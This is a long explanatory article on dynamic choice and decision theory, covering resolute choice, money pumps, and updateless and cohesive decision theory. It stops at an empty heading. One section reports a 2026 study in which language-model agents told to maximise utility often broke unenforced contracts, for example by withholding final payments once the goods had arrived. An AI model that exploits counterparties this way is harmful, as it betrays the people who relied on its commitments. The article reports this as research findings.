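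The two problems also look the same on day 20, with the same boxes, sums and forecast accuracy, yet she acts differently in them because of when she gained the power to rewrite herself. If she had gained it on day 4, she would have taken one box in both. A follower of CDT therefore has reason to rewrite herself as early as she can, but in Meacham's version the forecast is made before her birth, so she can never do it early enough.

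After the rewrite, she no longer decides afresh. Facing a predictor who examined her on day 15, she leaves $1,000 that CDT now recommends taking. A defender of the present-based view need not see this as a contradiction. Her choice on day 10 was the best one available by her own standards at the time, much like the decision of the man who took the drug, and DiGiovanni agrees that it might be reasonable to convince oneself in advance of a theory that one now thinks mistaken. He worries about agents who mistake an intention for a commitment. If such an agent could still have decided otherwise, the predictor may never have expected her to leave the $1,000, in which case she gives it up and gains nothing.

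## Keeping to a plan once it is adopted: resolute choice

The saver with two accounts could get her best outcome, 100 on day 11, only by arranging a penalty of more than 10 for closing the open account early. She would need no penalty if she could decide on day 0 to wait, and then wait on day 10 because she had decided to. This is *resolute choice*, carrying out an adopted plan even at a node where one would now prefer another act. Parfit's hitchhiker could use it too. If she resolves in the desert to pay, and is someone who keeps her resolutions, the driver sees that she means it and takes her to the city.

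A resolute agent gives up separability. Her act at a node depends on a decision she made earlier, even though that decision changed none of the payoffs still ahead of her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Edward McClennen, David Gauthier and Michael Bratman among the philosophers who think that rationality sometimes calls for this. They give different reasons and disagree about which plans a rational agent will keep.

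### A bargain among one person's selves

McClennen developed the idea in his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). In the chapter *Connections*, he explains that he was addressing the problem of agents who are dynamically inconsistent because they evaluate prospects in a way that does not fit expected utility. He argued that such an agent need not change how she evaluates prospects, because she can avoid the practical harm of inconsistency by being resolute.

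A resolute agent compares all the plans open to her at the outset, adopts the one she likes best and carries it out. McClennen defends this where it serves her later selves as well as her present one. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) quotes his description of it as "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". The arrangement must leave no self worse off than sophisticated choice would, and at least one better off. The saver's case meets this standard:

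| Course | Result | Value on day 0 | Value on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated: take the locked account | 80 on day 11 | 6.67 | 40 |
| Resolute: open the other account and wait | 100 on day 11 | 8.33 | 50 |
| Naive: open it, then close it early | 60 on day 10 | 5.45 | 60 |

On day 10 she would most like to take the 60. But if she had known on day 0 that she would take it, she would have chosen the locked account. Her day 10 self is also better off being resolute than she would have been with that account.

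*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* raises the question of whether people are psychologically capable of resolute choice. Sophisticated choice is credible because each self does what it prefers when its turn comes, whereas a resolute plan relies on a later self that would rather do something else. Resoluteness also makes decision trees harder to solve. When a choice at one node depends on other parts of the tree, an agent can no longer find her best course just by working back from the last nodes.

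### Choosing whole courses of action

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) begins with a case adapted from David Hume. One farmer's crops will be ripe next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both do better if they harvest the two fields together than if each works alone, but the first farmer would do best by accepting help and giving none in return. He is about to retire to Florida, has no particular feeling for his neighbour, and is a poor liar. She will help him only if she believes that he will help her. If he decides afresh when her crops are ripe, he will refuse. She can foresee this, so they each harvest alone.

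Gauthier thinks this farmer is wrong about what his reasons are. Someone who wants his life to go as well as possible should compare the whole courses of action that he can choose. He cannot choose to give a sincere assurance and then break it, because giving it sincerely involves intending to keep it, though he might still break it later. The best course he can choose is to give the assurance and keep it, and this gives him a reason to help when the time comes.

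Gauthier imagines an objector who accepts that the farmer has this reason but thinks that, on the day, the gain from staying at home outweighs it. Gauthier replies that a rational farmer would know beforehand which reason was stronger, and so could not give the assurance. The objector then proposes that the strength of the two reasons changes, so that the farmer can sincerely promise help next week and rationally withhold it the week after. Gauthier replies that if the farmer foresees this change, he still cannot sincerely promise.

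These replies show that the farmer must believe he will have sufficient reason to help, but not that he will have it. A critic can accept Gauthier's account of sincerity and still conclude that rational farmers who care nothing for each other will harvest alone. Gauthier finds this conclusion troubling because it makes rationality a handicap. A lack of strength or skill limits what a farmer can do, but rationality is about choosing among the acts he can do. If his reasons come from the aim of making his life go well, acting on them successfully should not predictably make it go worse.

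*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) sums up Gauthier's procedure as a comparison that an agent makes when the time comes to keep an assurance. She compares how well she will do if she keeps it with how well she would have done if she had never given it. If keeping it would leave her worse off than never having given it, she may do whatever she now prefers. Otherwise she should keep it. The farmer who helps his neighbour is still better off than if he had harvested alone, so he should help.

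Gauthier once held a stronger view about following useful dispositions. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) describes a man who trains himself to ignore threats because he can expect this to keep him free. By bad luck, another man then threatens to blow them both up unless he hands over a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational, even though it would kill him, but later revised his view. Under the two questions, ignoring the threat is not rational, since dying is worse than never having had the disposition.

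### Plans one would regret dropping

Bratman (1999), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, points out that we often settle on partial plans in advance, fill them in as time passes and then carry them out. This lets us organise our own activities and coordinate with other people, which would be difficult if we dropped a plan whenever our preferences wavered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concludes that we are under a general rational pressure to keep a plan as long as it has no problems. He also thinks a planner should consider how she will see things when the plan is complete, and avoid changing it in ways she will later regret.

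In the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of the self-torturer, a man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, each passing slightly more electric current through his body than the last. Every week he may go up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he prefers to go up. But the high settings are excruciating, and he would rather stay at 0 than end at 1,000.

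Suppose he plans to stop at setting 20. When he gets there, one more step would bring $10,000 and no noticeable pain. If this is reason enough to change his plan, it will be reason enough every week after that, and he will end up with $10 million and in agony. He would regret this, so Bratman's condition supports keeping the plan. Bratman does not treat avoiding regret as an absolute rule, because regret is sometimes misguided.

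In this account the self-torturer acts against his preference at setting 20. Bratman has since moved away from that idea. According to the Encyclopedia, his work from 2014 and 2018 suggests that when it is rational for an agent to keep a plan that his current preferences do not favour, there may be rational pressure on him to change those preferences. If the self-torturer gives in to that pressure, he stops because he now prefers to stop. This makes resoluteness less mysterious, but it brings Bratman closer to those who think that only the agent's present attitudes count.

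### Whether to drink the toxin

The three views differ most clearly over the toxin puzzle. Suppose the agent managed at midnight to intend to drink the toxin. It is now the afternoon, the million dollars is in her account, and the vial is in front of her.

| View | What she compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| McClennen | Carrying out the plan, and what a sophisticated agent would have got | Drink |
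| Gauthier | Drinking, and never having formed the intention | Drink |
| Bratman | How she will look back on drinking, and on not drinking | Don't drink |

A sophisticated agent would have ended up with no illness and no money. Both at midnight and in the afternoon, the agent prefers a million dollars and a day of illness to that outcome, so the plan meets McClennen's standard. It also passes Gauthier's test, because without the intention to drink the toxin, she would not have received the million. The Encyclopedia reports that both philosophers regard drinking it as rationally required if she was right to adopt the plan.

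Under Bratman's condition, she considers instead how she will feel that evening. If she does not drink, she will be healthy and rich and will have nothing to regret, so the condition gives her no reason to keep her plan. This fits the common intuition that drinking would be pointless. But she can foresee at midnight that she will not drink, so she cannot form the intention to drink and never receives the money.

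Philosophers widely agree that the self-torturer should stop at some point, and all three views can explain why, so the toxin puzzle is the better test between them. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, rejects Gauthier's argument that drinking is rational because intending to drink was rational. He also rejects the suggestion that the agent has made a promise to herself, since an intention is not a promise. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, also criticises Gauthier's and McClennen's treatments.

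### Money pumps

Resolute choice also matters to a long-running argument about which preferences are rational. In a *money pump*, someone offers an agent a series of trades, each of which she wants, and she ends up with what she had at the start but less money. The man from the first section who prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A can be exploited this way. He begins with C and $100.

| Trade | Computer afterwards | Money afterwards |
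|---|---|---|
| Start | C | $100 |
| Pay $1 to swap C for B | B | $99 |
| Pay $1 to swap B for A | A | $98 |
| Pay $1 to swap A for C | C | $97 |

If he knows all the offers in advance, and refusing one ends the series, he can protect himself by looking ahead. He will accept the third trade if he gets to it, so accepting the second would leave him with C and $97. He prefers B and $99, so he stops after one trade.

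*Money Pump with Foresight* showed that foresight does not protect the man from a more persistent trader. Suppose the trader will come on exactly three days, each time offering the next computer in the cycle for $1, whether or not the man accepted before. On the third day he will accept whatever the trader offers. By backward induction, he will also accept on the second day. If he still has C then, for example, accepting both remaining offers gets him A, while waiting until the third day gets him only B. On the first day he therefore expects to finish with A and $98 if he refuses, and with C and $97 if he accepts. He prefers C to A even at the cost of an extra dollar, so he accepts, knowing that he will end up with the computer he started with and $3 less.

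This reasoning depends on what he would do after refusing on the first day, and he himself would consider that refusal a mistake. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) think it implausible that an agent would still trust her own rationality after acting irrationally. They identify a class of decision problems in which this worry does not arise.

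A resolute agent can avoid either pump by planning to make at most two trades and keeping to that plan. If he stops with A and $98, he has a different computer from the one he started with and has paid for the change. He will want to make the third trade but won't. However, being resolute does not determine which plan he should adopt. He prefers one trade to none, two to one and three to two, but none to three, so for every plan there is another he likes better.

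Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses pumps of this kind to defend the axioms of expected utility theory as requirements of rationality. If he succeeds, the agents McClennen wanted to help are irrational from the start. Gustafsson counts resoluteness among the influential objections to his method and devotes a section of the book to arguing against it. One reply to resoluteness is that a policy of never completing a pump forces the man to turn down a trade he prefers, only because his preferences are cyclic. This is a reasonable complaint about the preferences, but it doesn't show that a resolute man with such preferences would lose his money.

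### Options that cannot be ranked

An agent without cyclic preferences can also do badly if some of his options cannot be ranked. Two options are *incommensurable* if neither is better and they are not equally good. The Encyclopedia's example is Kay, who can take her children on a six-day beach holiday or spend two months on a painting course. She finds neither better. Adding a seventh day at the beach improves the holiday but does not make it better than the course. If the two had been equally good, the extra day would have made the holiday better than the course.

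The philosopher John Broome applies this to the biblical story of Abraham, whom God commands to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are incommensurable. Abraham may then reasonably set out, and at the foot of the mountain he may reasonably turn back, since saving Isaac is still no worse than obeying God. But these two reasonable choices together produce a result that is definitely worse than staying at home, because by then he has damaged the trust between himself and his son.

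The pressure to keep plans that Bratman describes prevents this. Abraham may decide either to obey or to refuse, but he should then carry out his decision unless a problem with it emerges. This doesn't require him to act against a preference, because at the foot of the mountain he doesn't prefer turning back to going on. He only has to pass up an alternative that would also have been acceptable. Resoluteness is therefore easier to defend here than in the toxin puzzle, where the agent prefers not to drink.

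### Why a past decision should count

Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, asks why an agent's perspective when she acts should not settle what is rational for her. He answers that a person who commits to a course of action expects her later self to be "swept along" by taking part in a story she understands as her own. This may explain how people keep their resolutions. But the toxin drinker might reasonably ask whether she ought to let herself be swept along when she can see that stopping would be better.

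*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* raises a similar question against Gauthier and McClennen for cases where an agent's preferences change. Its example is someone who plans to watch one television episode during a coffee break, then wants a second, and afterwards wishes she had stopped at one. Gauthier judges ways of deliberating by how well they serve the agent's preferences. On day 0 the saver's preferences favour a way of deliberating that makes her wait, but by day 10 they favour one that lets her close the account and take the 60. The standard changes with her preferences, so Gauthier can't use it to criticise her on day 10 for giving in.

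In later work Gauthier appealed to people's preferences about similar choices far in the future. Even while tempted, the saver probably wants to resist comparable temptations next year, and Gauthier argued that she should follow that preference in the present case too. The 2017 paper replies that making an exception just this once would serve her current preferences even better. She could reject the exception only if she cared about treating like cases alike, and people who want to serve their own ends effectively need not care about that.

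McClennen's idea of cooperation between selves has a different difficulty. If the saver's day 0 self and day 10 self are separate agents, the later one never agreed to the arrangement. If they are one agent, she has simply changed her mind. If the first farmer's neighbour decided, after helping him, that she would rather harvest alone, it would be strange for him to insist on helping her because of their bargain. The paper concludes that no plausible account of the selves makes them both separate enough to bargain and united enough for the earlier self's resolution to bind the later one.

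These objections are much weaker where preferences stay fixed. The hitchhiker, the farmer and the toxin drinker want the same things throughout, so each can still agree afterwards that being resolute served her well. Someone who is tempted may also have stable underlying desires that her momentary preferences misrepresent. In that case she should resist because doing so serves what she really wants, and no special theory of plans is needed to explain why.

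### When to think again

Hardly anyone thinks that a rational person must keep every plan. Gauthier allows an agent to change her mind if she was mistaken about her situation when she gave the assurance, circumstances turned out differently than she reasonably expected, or her values and priorities have changed. The last exception is hard to limit, because the saver wants something different on day 10 from what she wanted on day 0. A defender of resolute choice has to explain why this is a temptation to resist and not a change in her priorities.

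An example from the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou shows that an earlier preference should not always override a later one. A woman makes a well-informed decision to give birth without an epidural, then asks for one during labour. The 2017 paper suggests that her request may express what she really cares about better than her earlier resolution did.

Bratman separates the question of when to reconsider a plan from that of what to do after reconsidering it. People have limited time and attention, so they rely on habits that determine when they think again. Someone on her way to catch a train does not review her decision to travel at every street corner. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman proposes judging such habits by their general results, so it can be rational not to reconsider on a particular occasion even if reconsidering would have revealed something better. He limits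 the proposal to avoid what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship", following a rule even when one can see that breaking it would be better. The limitation matters for the toxin drinker, who has all the time she needs and knows exactly what drinking will do.

### Stopping in time without a plan

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that people can resist many temptations without a plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in a 2012 paper they trace the self-torturer's trouble to his vague goal. No single step ruins his aim of avoiding extreme pain, just as no single hour away from the desk prevents an author from writing a good book. But an author who left her desk every time she preferred to do something else would never finish.

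They illustrate this with a person who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web. No single extra second of browsing will stop her from finishing, but enough of them will. On their view, her goal permits her to return to work even when browsing would be slightly better at that moment, and rationality requires her to use such permissions often enough to finish the memo. She need not decide in advance when to stop browsing, or stop at exactly that time if she does. This explains why the self-torturer should stop somewhere without having to explain why he should stop at setting 20 rather than 21. It helps less with the toxin, where the agent faces a single choice and has no later chance to make up for it.

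In a 2023 book discussed in the Encyclopedia, Andreou argues that practical rationality depends on an agent's judgements of whether outcomes are acceptable, as well as on preferences between pairs of options. The self-torturer's preferences form a loop, so he can't rank the settings from best to worst, but he can still recognise that setting 1,000 is unacceptable and setting 20 is not. The Encyclopedia also cites her 2022 book for an extended treatment of commitment and resoluteness.

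### Contracts between AI agents

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and colleagues (2026) use resolute choice to ask when an AI agent has reason to keep a contract that nobody will enforce. In their simplest model, one party accepts or rejects a contract. If she accepts, she performs her side, and the other party then complies or exploits her. The following payoffs illustrate the model with a supplier who decides first and a customer who decides second.

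| Outcome | Customer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0 | 0 |
| Both comply | 50 | 50 |
| Customer pays nothing | 130 | −30 |
| Customer withholds the last payment | 60 | 40 |

Suppose first that the customer can only comply or pay nothing, and that the supplier knows which plan he has adopted before she decides whether to accept the contract. If he plans to pay nothing, she refuses and he gets 0. If he plans to comply, she accepts and he gets 50. A resolute customer therefore adopts the plan to comply and carries it out, although he could get 130 by breaking it once she has performed. The result depends on three assumptions: both parties gain if both comply, the supplier is worse off being exploited than having no contract, and she can foresee his plan.

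Once the supplier has accepted, the customer always does at least as well by exploiting her as by complying, so a customer who decides afresh has no reason to comply. Resoluteness does not protect her from smaller breaches. If the customer plans to withhold only the last payment, she still does better by accepting than by refusing, and he gets 60 instead of 50, so this is the best plan for him to adopt.

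A party who always complies is also open to exploitation by the other. Sajja and colleagues show that a resolute agent can do better by complying only until the other party breaks the contract. This deters early breaches, because the injured party can withhold everything still to come, but it does little to deter a breach at the very end. Repeated dealings can deter breaches even when the parties are not resolute. If both parties always detect a breach and respond by never cooperating again, complying is the better choice for those who care enough about the future. With the figures above, a customer tempted to pay nothing would comply if he valued each round at least about 62% as much as the one before.

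Sajja and colleagues tested three language models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, in ContractSim, a simulation in which a customer buys meals from a caterer over 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but where prices and supplies were most uncertain, many of the contracts left one side worse off than no deal. The researchers tested separately whether the models would keep contracts, using 180 contracts they had generated themselves and 4,860 games against programmed partners. The main instructions simply told the models to maximise their own utility.

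Against a programmed supplier that complied until the customer broke the contract, GPT-5.6 Sol broke it first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment once all the goods had arrived. It earned an average utility of 366.1, compared with 343.8 for a programmed customer that followed the same conditional rule as the supplier. Models also broke contracts as suppliers, though less often:

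| Supplier | Average profit | Games in which it broke the contract first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.9 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.7 | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7 | 28.9% |
| Programmed conditional complier | 49.0 | 2.8% |

Breaches remained common even when a supplier could fulfil the contract 95% of the time, so difficulty does not seem to explain them. Telling the models not to be the first to break a contract, or giving them incentives such as repeated dealings, reduced the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but often lowered utility substantially.

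In the performance games, Sajja and colleagues gave each model a contract already in force, so it never had to win its partner's acceptance by adopting a plan to comply. The breaches therefore show that models told to maximise utility often decide afresh whether to comply, but not that they abandon plans of their own. This is a more limited conclusion about resolute choice than the researchers' own, which is that the models put narrow self-interest ahead of the commitments that would secure the gains from trade.

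### When there was no plan

A human agent can also face a choice she has not planned for. In a variant of the harvest story from *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, the two farmers have never spoken about helping each other. The first harvests half his field, takes a break, and comes back to find that his neighbour has finished the job, expecting him to return the favour. Kindness or respect for custom might lead him to help her. But he gave no assurance, so Gauthier's argument gives him no reason to help.

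The agent in counterfactual mugging is in the same position. She first hears of the game after the coin toss, so she has no earlier resolution to carry out. If Omega had described the game a minute before the toss, she could have resolved to pay, and a resolute agent would then have handed over the $100. The coin, the sums and Omega's forecast are the same in both cases, but resolute choice supports paying only if she hears about the game before the toss.

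## Choosing the policy the prior would choose: updateless decision theory

An agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) works out which policy has the highest expected utility under her prior, then does what that policy prescribes for the observation she has made. Unlike resolute choice, this doesn't depend on what she resolved earlier or on whether she saw the problem coming. In counterfactual mugging, she can first work out the policy when Omega is already asking for the money. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes such an agent as acting as if she had made every commitment she would have liked to make, without having to think of them all beforehand.

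### The procedure

The agent goes through four steps:

1. List every policy she could follow.
2. Calculate the expected utility of each policy under her prior.
3. Pick the policy with the highest expected utility.
4. Look up the act that this policy assigns to the observation she has actually made, and perform it.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the calculation in this form:

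```
EU(f)  =  sum over all E of   M(f, E) × U(E)

f*     =  the policy f with the highest EU(f)

act    =  f*(X)
```

Here f is a policy, E is a complete possible history, and U(E) is the utility of that history. M(f, E) is the prior probability of E if the agent's policy is f. X is the observation she has actually made. X appears only in the last line, so she can find f* before she observes anything. As McAllister points out, an agent who remembers f* never needs to calculate an expected utility again.

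The formula can handle predictors because M(f, E) depends on the whole policy, so what the agent would do on one observation can change the probability of any history, including those in which she observes something else.

An updateless agent still uses observations to decide what to do. The best policy for the car buyer from the first section is to buy only after a pass, so she acts on the mechanic's verdict just as she would if she updated. She doesn't raise her prior of 0.5 to 0.8 after a pass, but she still takes the mechanic's reliability into account when she calculates the policy's value. Under the prior, the policy gives her a 40% chance of buying a sound car and a 10% chance of buying an unsound one, so it is worth 0.4 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 1,500 = 250. *UDT1.01*, a 2024 introduction to the subject, says that "observations are for locating yourself". The agent uses them to find her place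 in the decision tree, but she still counts the branches she is not on when she evaluates a policy.

The number of policies grows extremely fast. Suppose an agent chooses between two acts at the start of each of ten rounds and makes one of two possible observations at the end of each. She could have to choose in any of 1,023 situations, so she has 2^1023 policies to compare, a number with 308 digits. *UDT1.01* describes the computation this search requires as double-exponential. UDT is therefore a definition of the best choice, and any real agent could only approximate it.

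### The version of August 2009

Wei Dai published the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), dated 13 August on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been telling the forum about his own "timeless decision theory" but had not published it. Dai combined ideas from the forum's discussions with some of his own. Yudkowsky's *Updateless decision theories* (2016) credits the theory jointly to Dai and to Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging.

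Dai described an AI's decision algorithm, S, which receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data and returns a string Y. He treated the world as a program that runs S, perhaps in several places, and S returns the same Y wherever it receives X. Its output also determines the output of any other code in the world that must give the same answer, such as an accurate predictor's model of S. For each possible Y, S works out how the world program would run if it returned that Y, then returns the one with the best expected result. If several programs might describe the world, S weights the result under each by that program's probability.

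Counterfactual mugging can be written as a short program in this setting. (Dai's version has the agent lose on heads, but this one uses the same sides as the first section.) If the coin lands tails, the program runs S on the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". If the coin lands heads, the program runs Omega's forecast of what S would return on "tails" and adds $10,000 if the forecast is "give $100". S's output on "tails" therefore matters in both branches.

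This also explains how Dai could do without updating. Suppose S receives the input X, and in one of the possible worlds S never receives X and nothing depends on what S would return if it did. S's choice of output Y then doesn't affect that world's value, so S can leave the world out of the comparison without setting its probability to zero. For the same reason, S can ignore most of the worlds that an updating agent would rule out. It can't ignore the heads branch of the mugging, because Omega's payment there depends on what S would return on "tails".

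Dai used an urn containing five red and five white balls to show that his method could reproduce ordinary learning. An AI must predict the probability that each ball drawn will be red, and its score is higher the more probability it gives to the colour that comes up. The policy with the best average score is to state the proportion of red balls among those left in the urn. That proportion is 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball is drawn and 3/8 after two. An agent would reach the same probabilities by conditioning.

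Dai left a large gap in the design. An algorithm may be unable to prove what would follow from each answer it could return, so he simply assumed that it had a "mathematical intuition" for estimating those consequences. A later section discusses uncertainty about logic.

### Two copies and the correction of 2010

An agent following the 2009 version, now called UDT1 or UDT 1.0, chooses the best output for the input it has received. Dai had assumed that choosing each output this way would produce the best overall policy. In February 2010 he published a counterexample and a corrected version, UDT1.1.

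Omega tells an agent that it has copied her and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns her own number and then chooses option A or option B without communicating with the other. Each receives $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

Copy 1 has to work out what would happen if her decision algorithm returned A on the input "1". That depends on what the algorithm would then return on the input "2". If she thinks it would also return A, then by symmetry returning B on "1" would mean returning B on "2", so she expects to get nothing whichever she chooses. If she instead thinks it would return B on "2", then by symmetry A and B both seem to bring $10, so she is indifferent and may as well choose A because it comes first in the alphabet. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so both get nothing.

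An agent who follows UDT1.1 puts her number aside and ranks the four possible policies:

| On input "1" | On input "2" | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies tie for best, so the agent still needs a way to break ties. But the tie is now between whole policies, and both give the copies different options. Because the copies run the same calculation and break ties in the same way, they choose the same row of the table. Copy 1 looks up her number and chooses A, and copy 2 looks up hers and chooses B.

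An agent who chooses each act separately can also go wrong when there is no tie. In an example from LessWrong, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers her either $10 or $20. He also simulates what she would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and she gets nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose she sees heads, and her prior gives a 90% chance that she would choose $10 on tails, whatever she does now. Choosing $10 then has an expected value of $9 and choosing $20 only $2, so she chooses $10. If she has the same expectation about heads when she sees tails, she will choose $10 then too, and her expectations will turn out to be right. An agent who ranks policies chooses $20 both times, because that policy is worth $20, while always choosing $10 is worth $10 and mixing the two is worth nothing.

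*UDT1.01* explains this by treating the agent's possible selves, one for each observation, as players in a game who all want the same thing. Such a game can have several Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no player would gain by changing only her own choice. Both selves choosing $10 is an equilibrium, since either would get nothing by switching to $20 alone. They can reliably reach the better equilibrium only if the agent chooses for both together. Dai's correction assumes that the players share one program and one set of preferences. He doubted that a similar method would produce a fair result among agents who want different things.

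### The mugging and the hitchhiker calculated

In counterfactual mugging the agent has nothing to decide if the coin lands heads, so she compares two policies:

| Policy | Heads (0.5) | Tails (0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | +10,000 | −100 | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She has seen tails, so she looks up her policy's act for tails and pays the $100. She knows the coin landed tails and does not expect to receive the $10,000. If someone offered her a bet on how the coin had landed, with no predictor involved, her policy would be to bet on what she saw. She pays here because she ranked the policies before using her observation, and the policy of paying ranked higher, since it gives up $100 on tails to gain $10,000 on heads.

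Omega need not be a perfect predictor. If it predicts correctly with probability p, a policy of paying is worth 5,000 × p − 50 and a policy of refusing is worth 5,000 × (1 − p), so paying is better whenever p is above 0.505.

In this version of Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver's forecasts are 99% accurate. Being left in the desert is worth 0, being rescued is worth 1,000,000, and paying the driver is worth −1,000.

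| Policy | Chance of rescue | Value if rescued | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in the city | 0.99 | 999,000 | 989,010 |
| Keep the money | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

On reaching the city, an agent who follows UDT pays, because that is what the best policy requires. An agent who updates now assigns rescue a probability of 1 in both rows, so she compares only the values and keeps the money. Here too the predictor can be far from perfect, since with these figures paying is the better policy if the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

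The same procedure works for both stories because M(f, E) can reflect effects on the payoff in another branch as well as on the chance of reaching the present one. An agent following it would also drink the toxin in Kavka's puzzle if the scanner's midnight reading depends on what she would do in the afternoon.

An agent who follows UDT does not do better on every occasion. About one in a hundred of the hitchhikers who would keep their money reach the city anyway, and they finish $1,000 ahead of everyone who pays. An agent who pays Omega loses $100 and gets nothing in return. UDT guarantees only that no other policy does better on average over the agent's prior. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) give the general reason in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. An agent who ranks policies can choose any policy that an updating agent would follow, along with some that an updating agent cannot.

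### Why committing in advance adds nothing

A CDT agent who hears about the mugging before Omega has made its forecast would pay up to $4,950 for a contract that forced her to hand over the $100. A UDT agent would pay nothing for that contract or any other precommitment.

A precommitment either removes some of her later options or attaches a penalty to them. Removing options leaves her fewer policies to choose from, and a penalty makes some policies worse without improving the others, so neither can make the best available policy better than f*. She also doesn't need the precommitment to carry out f*, because she repeats the same calculation at every observation and gets the same answer. The precommitment therefore leaves her expected utility unchanged at best, and lowers it if she has to give up anything to arrange it.

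A follower of UDT also never has a reason to avoid information. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a follower of EDT who is about to face two transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold. Without it, she would take both boxes if she saw that the large one was full, so the predictor would foresee this and leave it empty. A follower of UDT doesn't need the blindfold, because she can already choose a policy of leaving the $1,000 behind whatever she sees.

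This argument assumes, among other things, that the agent's prior and goals stay fixed. If she will use a different prior tomorrow, she may rank the policies differently then, which would give her a reason to restrict her later choices today. Similarly, if the saver from the earlier sections ranked policies on day 10 by what she wanted on day 10, she would close the account, so on day 0 she would still want to arrange a penalty.

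The agent must also be able to finish the calculation. Someone who has to decide in a hurry may miss the best policy, so it might be sensible for her to work it out when she has time and commit to it. A perfect follower of UDT would not need to commit in advance.

Finally, predictors must respond only to the agent's policy. Suppose the driver in the desert is a poor judge of faces and takes only passengers who have signed an enforceable contract. Signing is then worth 999,000 to the hitchhiker, and a sincere disposition to pay is worth nothing without a signature. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a more extreme case, in which a predictor rewards only agents who always choose the act that comes first in the alphabet. They consider it unfair to reward or punish an agent for how she decides, but not for what she is predicted to do.

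Yudkowsky defines a problem as fair for an updateless theory if the agent's payoff depends on what she would do given any input, including inputs she never receives. For a theory that updates, the payoff may depend only on her behaviour on the inputs she did receive. Counterfactual mugging is fair by the first definition and unfair by the second, since Omega pays on heads for what the agent would have done on tails. Calling the mugging unfair therefore restates the disagreement about it and doesn't settle who is right.

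### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham arrived at nearly the same rule at about the same time, in his paper on the Binding Principle. He called it *cohesive decision theory*. It ranks comprehensive strategies, which cover every decision problem the agent could face:

```
CoEU(CS)  =  sum over all worlds w of   ic(w : CS) × iu(w)
```

CS is the supposition that the agent acts according to a particular comprehensive strategy. The term ic(w : CS) is the probability her initial credences give to world w on that supposition, and iu(w) is the utility w initially had for her. She should perform the act prescribed by a strategy that maximizes the sum.

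Like UDT, the rule requires no earlier plan, foresight or willpower, which is how Meacham distinguishes it from the proposals of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen. Evidence also guides action much as it does in UDT. Meacham defines a decision problem to include the agent's current credences, so a strategy can prescribe different acts depending on what the agent has learned, even though she ranks the strategies by her initial credences.

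The formula uses initial utilities, so a saver who followed it would wait on day 10 for her 100. Meacham gives a second version that depends only on the agent's present state of mind. It replaces her initial utilities with her current ones, and her initial credences with an average of what she now thinks they might have been. Under this version, the saver closes the account on day 10. Dai's algorithm resembles the first version because its designer writes a permanent utility function into it.

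Meacham says more than Dai about what "initial" means. He admits that using the agent's literal first credences would be arbitrary, since they have no more authority than her last ones. He prefers to read ic as her *ur-priors*, the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. Suppose an agent came into existence already certain that Omega's coin had landed tails. She would refuse to pay if she used her literal first credences, which give heads no weight, but she would pay if she used her ur-priors, which would presumably give heads a probability of one half. Dai's formulation leaves the choice open, and a later section examines which prior an updateless agent should use.

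Meacham also asks whether a decision rule *recommends itself*. For an agent with given beliefs and desires, a rule does this if the strategies its followers carry out are among those it ranks highest. He considers only agents who expect to update by conditioning, to keep the same utilities and almost never to break the rule, because bad memory and weak will are not faults in the rule. Even for these agents, EDT fails the test when both boxes are transparent, and CDT fails it in the case of Satan's Apple. Cohesive decision theory passes, although the test strictly applies only to its second version, because Meacham defined the test for rules that depend on the agent's current state.

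He left open how to calculate ic(w : CS). A causal version considers what adopting the strategy would bring about, and an evidential version conditions on the agent's following it. The two give different results when a Newcomb predictor makes her forecast before the agent is born. An agent using the causal version takes both boxes, as a follower of CDT does, while an agent using the evidential version takes only one, because following a one-box strategy is strong evidence of a full box. Both versions use the same initial credences, so updating doesn't explain the difference.

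### Functional decision theory

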